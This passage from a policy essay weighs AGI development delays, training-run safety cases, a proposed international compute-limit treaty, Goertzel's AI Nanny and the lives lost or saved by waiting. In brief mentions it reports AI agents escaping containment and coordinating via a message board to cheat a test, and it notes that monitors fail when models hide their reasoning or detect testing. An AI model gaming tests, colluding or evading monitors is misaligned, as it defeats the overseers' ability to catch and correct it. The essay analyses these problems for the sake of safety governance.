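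Anthropic, by contrast, did not attribute its delay to a particular incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the first stage of training for the next model would move from November to January, and later still if safety had not improved enough by then. More than 100 employees moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although other news may have contributed.

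### Safety cases

OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), that developers should have to document why they think training is safe before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. These structured documents would ideally be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

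A simple safety case for a training run might claim that its agents will not harm anyone outside the company. The argument could rest on the kinds of measures that OpenAI has described:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | How the claim could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | Other AI agents tried to break out and failed | The new model finds a way out that the others missed |
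| Monitors would notice an attempt | Monitors caught bad behaviour that testers had planted | The model hides its reasoning better than the planted examples did |
| Staff could stop the run in time | A drill stopped all the agents within 35 seconds | Nobody realises that they should give the order |

The companies have moved towards the Institute's position on this point. A safety case requires the builder to give reasons for thinking a system safe before going ahead, and OpenAI would apply this to training as well as release. This is much less demanding than a proof, since evidence and judgement can support each claim. But it can expose an assumption that nobody has checked. If someone at OpenAI had been required in June to write that agents in separate environments could not communicate, someone else might have tested the claim.

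The value of a safety case depends on the people who judge it. At OpenAI, the company's leaders currently decide, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can usually assume that a new wing will follow the same physical laws as earlier ones. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that these and its other new requirements were slowing its releases.

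### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also weakened their commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had already reserved the right, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

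A respectable argument supports these exceptions. Suppose a careful company has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster with its first superhuman AGI, and a careless rival has a 15 per cent chance. If the careful company stops and the rival gets there first, the risk triples. But every company can believe it is the careful one. If they all reason this way, none will stop, however bad the evidence becomes, and each can blame the others.

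Competition can also weaken safeguards without anybody breaking a promise. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies will remove people from decisions once those people stop adding anything useful, because a rival that does so will work faster. He thinks this would happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

The record since February is better than these changes suggest. Nine months after giving up its pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model. OpenAI also paused, although it said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. But the delays so far have been short and neither company gave up its place among the leaders, so nobody yet knows what either would do if staying safe meant falling a year behind.

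### Two ways to read the record

A supporter of parallel development can say the approach is working roughly as intended. The systems failed while people could still stop them, and the failures led to better monitoring, offline training and a withheld model. No theorist could have designed all these protections in advance, because nobody knew in 2010 that 1,200 agents might set up a message board to cheat on a test.

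Someone closer to the Institute could reply that the companies are still learning to control one model while they train the next. The second escape at OpenAI came weeks after the company had strengthened its defences, and its models get harder to monitor as they improve. On this view, people have been lucky that the agents pursued nothing more ambitious than a high score, and competition will keep shortening the time available to learn.

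We can't tell which reading is right from the number of incidents found, because monitors miss some. If a company finds 45 serious incidents in a year, there were about 50 if its monitors catch 90 per cent, but about 150 if they catch only 30 per cent. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors notice. Chen and colleagues point to existing research that tests monitors this way against simulated misaligned AIs. The estimate will be too high if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted kind, which is likely for models that can tell when they are being tested. Still, a catch rate that held steady or rose over several generations of models would support the hopeful reading, while a falling one would support the Institute's.

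Before training a new model, a company could also publish the faults it expects and how often it expects them, so that outsiders could compare the list with what happened. If the lists became more accurate, the companies would be gaining the understanding that Goertzel hoped for, but if each generation kept failing in ways that nobody had listed, they would only be fixing faults after they appeared. It would also count in the companies' favour if they began to find serious failures before anyone was harmed, and if METR or a similar group could confirm that the repairs worked.

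The effect of competition is harder to test, because a test requires a company to have strong evidence of danger when stopping would be very expensive. Amodei has set up a mild version of that test by promising to extend Anthropic's delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on safety in January 2027.

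## Could AGI development be halted, and what would waiting cost?

For most of its history, the Institute did not campaign for a halt to AGI research. Muehlhauser opened his dialogue with Goertzel in January 2012 by listing points on which they seemed to agree. One was that people are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily, even though powerful technologies could destroy them. Goertzel had written almost the same thing in 2010. When the dialogue ended that spring, Goertzel noted that Muehlhauser had not said he wanted AGI development halted.

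At that time the Institute still hoped to solve the safety problem before anybody built an AGI, which would have made a halt unnecessary. In 2023, after losing most of that hope, it began to call for an international halt. Yudkowsky and Soares took this demand to the general public in their 2025 book. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises their position as a call for nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

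This doesn't contradict what Muehlhauser wrote in 2012, because he was talking about a voluntary halt. A company that stops alone loses ground to the companies that carry on. A ban on everyone removes that disadvantage if governments can find and stop violators.

### The agreement that the Institute drafted

In November 2025 the Institute's technical governance team published a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop AI from advancing until people can build superintelligence safely, which it thinks could take decades.

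Their argument does not depend on the Scary Idea. They maintain that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

The main limit is on the amount of computation that goes into training a model, counted in arithmetic operations:

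| Operations used in training | Status under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | Legal without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Legal only with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Illegal |

The upper limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the legal maximum. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

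Inspectors would enforce the limit by monitoring chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. The coalition would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access at first. Later, they might be able to use tamper-resistant devices on the chips to tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

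By a rough calculation, this would allow a small company to cheat by training a modest model in secret, but the company would have to hide about 130 chips to finish an illegal one in three months. The calculation assumes that each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, 16 chips reach the lower threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the upper one.

Limits on computation would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, and researchers find ways to halve that number every year, the model will fit under the legal limit in less than seven years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The research ban is probably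 the weakest part of the plan, because research is harder to detect than a large data centre, which uses a lot of electricity.

Countries that refused to cooperate would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, expose secrets to inspectors, hurt the industry and create some new opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they consider the race to superintelligence worse.

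### Would everybody stop?

Goertzel (2011) wrote in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would most likely see a fantastic opportunity rather than an example to follow.

Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the two countries must stop together and bring in the rest of the world. Goertzel's example is a good argument against a halt by one country, but it doesn't show that a joint halt would fail.

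Goertzel made a better objection in 2015, when he pointed out that governments struggle to control even nuclear weapons, which take special materials and expensive machinery and have no immediate commercial use. He thought AGI would be much harder to regulate. He was right about the commercial pressure, which has grown enormously since then. But the most advanced AI now also takes special materials and expensive machinery, so inspectors would have something to look for.

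Limiting computation would stop AGI only if AGI has to come from the kind of large-scale training that companies do today. Goertzel doesn't expect it to. If somebody could build an AGI on modest hardware with a design like Hyperon, governments would have to suppress the research itself, including Goertzel's, to prevent it.

He also warned that stopping every dangerous technology would take a "global police state", which probably wouldn't work anyway. The draft agreement is much narrower. Most of its inspectors would visit data centres, and ordinary people could go on using AI. But if cheap computers eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous models, inspectors will have to search far more places.

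Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for it. A halt is therefore more feasible than Goertzel's comparison with nuclear weapons suggested, but it will have to be more intrusive the longer governments wait.

### Who would be left in charge?

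In his 2025 essay, Goertzel gave two reasons why campaigning against AGI might make things worse. Fear could drive the work underground, where the least scrupulous people would do it, or lead to rules that put a small elite in control.

A ban that worked would avoid both dangers, since neither criminals nor the elite could build an AGI. Goertzel warns about a ban that only partly works, which universities and open-source projects would obey while an army or an intelligence service might continue in secret. Scher and colleagues try to address this by letting America and China verify each other's compliance instead of relying on trust. That gives each country a strong reason to catch the other cheating, but it gives smaller countries less protection if the two agree to bend the rules.

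Bostrom had discussed an international project in which a tightly controlled group, perhaps isolated from the outside world, would develop superintelligence. In 2015 Goertzel quoted Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and developer of educational technology, who called this "the highway to tyranny". Tsegaye expected the people with guns and money to control the chosen few, who might then use AGIs against everyone else.

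Goertzel objects to a monopoly on building AGI, and the draft agreement would not create one, because it would stop everybody. But a halt has to end some day, and somebody will then have to build the superintelligence. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it built eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help. That team would be the kind of elite Goertzel distrusts, and it would also have no competitors. The Institute needs a good answer to who would choose its members and who could overrule them.

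Goertzel holds that it takes a far stronger case to stop a project than to start one. People usually treat software this way, but they treat many dangerous things differently. A drug company can't sell a medicine without evidence that it is reasonably safe, and nobody has to prove that it will kill patients to keep it off the market. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison with nuclear power, where governments impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are far less likely than 10 per cent and would kill far fewer people.

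The regulation of medicines and reactors shows that a government can reasonably stop a project because of a moderate risk, but not that it should stop a whole field for decades. A regulator that rejects one reactor design usually lets engineers test another. Goertzel could accept such a rule for superhuman AGI and still build his toddler-level AI.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel didn't want an uncontrolled rush to superintelligence either. In 2010 he mentioned an "AGI Nanny" as one of humanity's options, and in 2011 he suggested it might be the best one. This machine would temporarily protect people from dangerous technology while they worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

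The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control an enormous number of robots. Its builders would give it these instructions, among others:

- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- Prevent people from developing technologies that threaten its work.
- Avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
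- Leave its own goals alone, and do not rapidly change its own intelligence.
- Listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals.
- Hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel reasoned that nobody could practically halt technology, which was letting fewer and less skilled people do more and more damage. He imagined a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining forces with terrorists. In his view, government agencies were too slow to monitor such threats, and a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He also thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. His 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presented the Nanny as a way humanity might deliberately hold back from superintelligence, a possibility Chalmers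 had raised.

Unlike a treaty, Goertzel's AI Nanny would cure diseases during the delay, so far fewer people would die while waiting. When a critic complained that people might solve the safety problem in 20 years and then have to wait another 180, Goertzel answered that nobody would be dying and everyone would be having a pretty good time.

In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that building a Nanny would require much of the same safety theory as building a Friendly AI. They were mostly right, because the builders would have to specify goals that would not go wrong when a very powerful machine pursued them, and make sure that the machine kept those goals. People could not tell whether the Nanny was following their instructions, just as an ape could not tell whether a human was following the ape's.

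Goertzel's partial answer was that goals would be far easier to keep stable in a machine that does not radically change itself than in one that constantly becomes more intelligent. This is reasonable, since the Nanny would not have to trust a long series of successors. But after 200 years it must choose a more intelligent AI and hand over control of the world, and deciding whether to trust that successor is the problem the Institute's mathematicians had been working on.

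Goertzel's reply to the fear that the Nanny might become a dictator is harder to accept. He asked what would cause it to change its goals, and warned against assuming that power corrupts machines as it corrupts people. Yet in his dialogue with Muehlhauser a few months later, he argued that intelligent systems would naturally drift away from some of the goals their builders gave them. If a machine whose goal is to make Mickey Mice would drift from that goal, the Nanny's builders need a reason to think their machine would keep its own.

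Goertzel admitted other weaknesses. A Nanny would need either much closer cooperation between the most powerful governments or one group willing to install it without asking anyone else. By 2015 he accepted that it would "in a sense be a kind of 'police state'", though he hoped for a compassionate one. He also imagined people discovering a fatal flaw just after switching it on, and answered only "Oops", without proposing a remedy.

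The most important difference between the Nanny and the draft agreement is that people might never regain control if the Nanny failed, whereas the agreement's collapse would return them to a race they already know.

### What a year of delay costs

In 2010, a commenter compared Goertzel's work to the Holocaust. Goertzel replied that people who avoided building a beneficial AGI because of speculative fears were "killing my grandma". He expected advanced AGI to cure diseases and greatly extend human life, so every year without it would mean deaths it could have prevented.

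Bostrom puts the number of deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AGI would prevent all of them, a year's delay would mean roughly 60 million deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. The delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk by about 0.73 percentage points (60/82).

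This means that for people now alive, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from, say, 10 per cent to 9, but not if it only lowers it to 9.5. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AGI prevents all deaths | 0.73 points |
| AGI prevents half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| AGI gives each person it saves 10 more years, while extinction costs people 40 years each | 0.18 points |
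| AGI prevents all deaths, and also ends a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other technologies | 0.93 points |
| AGI prevents all deaths, but has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if built now | 0.37 points |

In the last row, a smaller improvement is enough to justify the delay because the AGI is more dangerous. If there is an even chance that it would have killed everybody, there is also an even chance that the people who died during the delay would have died anyway.

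The calculation changes little if, as one objection holds, new medicines take years to develop even with an AGI's help. If the cures arrive ten years after the AGI, delaying the AGI by a year still delays the cures by a year.

Longer delays are harder to justify. On the same assumptions, a 30-year halt would lose about 1.8 billion lives, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 22 percentage points to save as many as it lost. This is a problem for anyone who wants to halt AI for decades because of a 10 per cent risk. Removing that risk entirely would save only 820 million lives on average, and a halt that loses 60 million lives a year would lose that many in about 14 years.

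A long halt makes much more sense for people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger. If AGI has a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone now, and 30 years of work could lower that to 10 per cent, then waiting raises the expected share of today's population that survives from 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. The Institute's governance team may be able to recruit people who think the risk is moderate, but they have less reason to support such a long halt unless they doubt that AGI would do much for medicine or care about more than the people now alive.

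### Counting people who do not exist yet

Many people do care about future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom concluded that counting those generations could make even very long delays the best choice if the delays lowered the risk of extinction.

If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose one billionth of that future, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average. By this reasoning, a one-point reduction is worth ten million years of delay. The deaths during those years would still be terrible, but they would hardly affect the total value of that future.

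Goertzel accepted part of this in 2015. He wrote that whether a benevolent AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300 mattered a great deal to him personally, since he would probably be alive in 2030, but that it might not matter much to society as a whole. He added that the timing could matter to society if humanity needed AGI to survive the next century.

For anyone who counts future people, this is a better argument than the one about his grandmother. Other technologies can also destroy the future, so waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases the risk from everything else. If engineered diseases and other dangers have a 0.2 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and AGI would remove them, safety research must lower the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points a year to justify waiting. Goertzel thought AGI was quite likely to save people from such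 dangers and not very likely to kill them all, though he admitted that both estimates were subjective. AGI may also help people make engineered diseases, which would weaken his case.

### Bostrom's later calculation

Bostrom returned to the question in 2026, this time counting only people who already exist. He had known for years that this would favour faster development. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, explains that people now alive may die within a century unless advanced technology saves them.

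He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease and building superintelligence to a risky operation, rejecting the popular comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could have a fatal heart attack first.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once, building it immediately increases life expectancy when

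(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

This is correct, but life expectancy is an average. With a 97 per cent chance of death, the average is 42 years instead of 40, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42. Almost nobody would accept probably dying at once for a small chance of a very long life. The calculation also leaves out people's wish for their children and their civilisation to survive them. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest worthwhile risk would drop to 33 per cent.

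Bostrom's paper is more useful on when to build superintelligence. The best delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and he finds that both very fast and very slow progress favour an early launch. Fast progress soon delivers most of the benefit of waiting, while very slow progress means that waiting achieves little. In his analysis, the longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

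The table below gives the delay, in whole years, that would save the most people now alive if the initial extinction risk were 20 per cent.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay if 0.73 per cent of people die each year | Best delay if 2.5 per cent die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 years | 3 years |
| 10 per cent | 11 years | None |
| 1 per cent | None | None |

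The table uses two death rates because Bostrom simplifies his model by assuming that everyone faces a constant risk of death. An average of 40 more years of life implies a risk of 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. Most people are young enough to survive a ten-year delay, so the lower rate is more realistic for a short halt. In the middle row, using the lower rate changes the answer from no delay to 11 years. The fairly short delays in Bostrom's paper may therefore be partly due to the simplification.

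Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds that people should move quickly until they can build an AGI, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles Goertzel's plan to study early AGIs before deciding about superhuman ones, and both assume that people can control such a system while they study it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

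In *full speed ahead*, Häggström described Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom had limited his conclusion in a note to the LessWrong version. He explained that he had planned a second analysis based on minimising the risk of extinction but had left it out for length, and that anyone looking for the best date overall would have to consider other important factors.

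Both of Bostrom's calculations can be right, because they count different people. Goertzel's appeal to his grandmother is strong if only present people matter and AGI can greatly extend their lives, but weak if the generations that extinction would prevent carry even modest weight. The Institute's long halt has the opposite problem, because people now alive would have to give up a possible cure for ageing to protect later generations.

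### Calls for a slower pace

In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

The statement called for much less than a proof, and it resembles Goertzel's original plan. In 2010 he suggested that "provably" safe might mean safe on assumptions that most scientists accept. He also wanted humanity to decide together whether to build a superhuman AGI. The statement applies only to superintelligence, so he could still build artificial toddlers in the meantime. The Institute's draft would stop AI development much earlier, before AI could automate AI research.

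By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, was also asking for a slower pace. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

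The American government was unwilling to impose a halt. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on training.

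In September, America and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Institute's plan depends on these two countries, so this is a necessary start. But a government can report an accident to a rival without letting the rival's inspectors into its data centres.

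Goertzel had written a year earlier that halting development was "next to impossible by this point" and that the important work was to raise AGIs well. His political forecast has held so far. Amodei's proposal also gives some support to Goertzel's fear of an elite, because a large company can easily afford resident evaluators and a small open-source project cannot. The Institute's draft is harder to suspect of favoring an elite, because it would stop everyone, including Anthropic and OpenAI, from training their next models.
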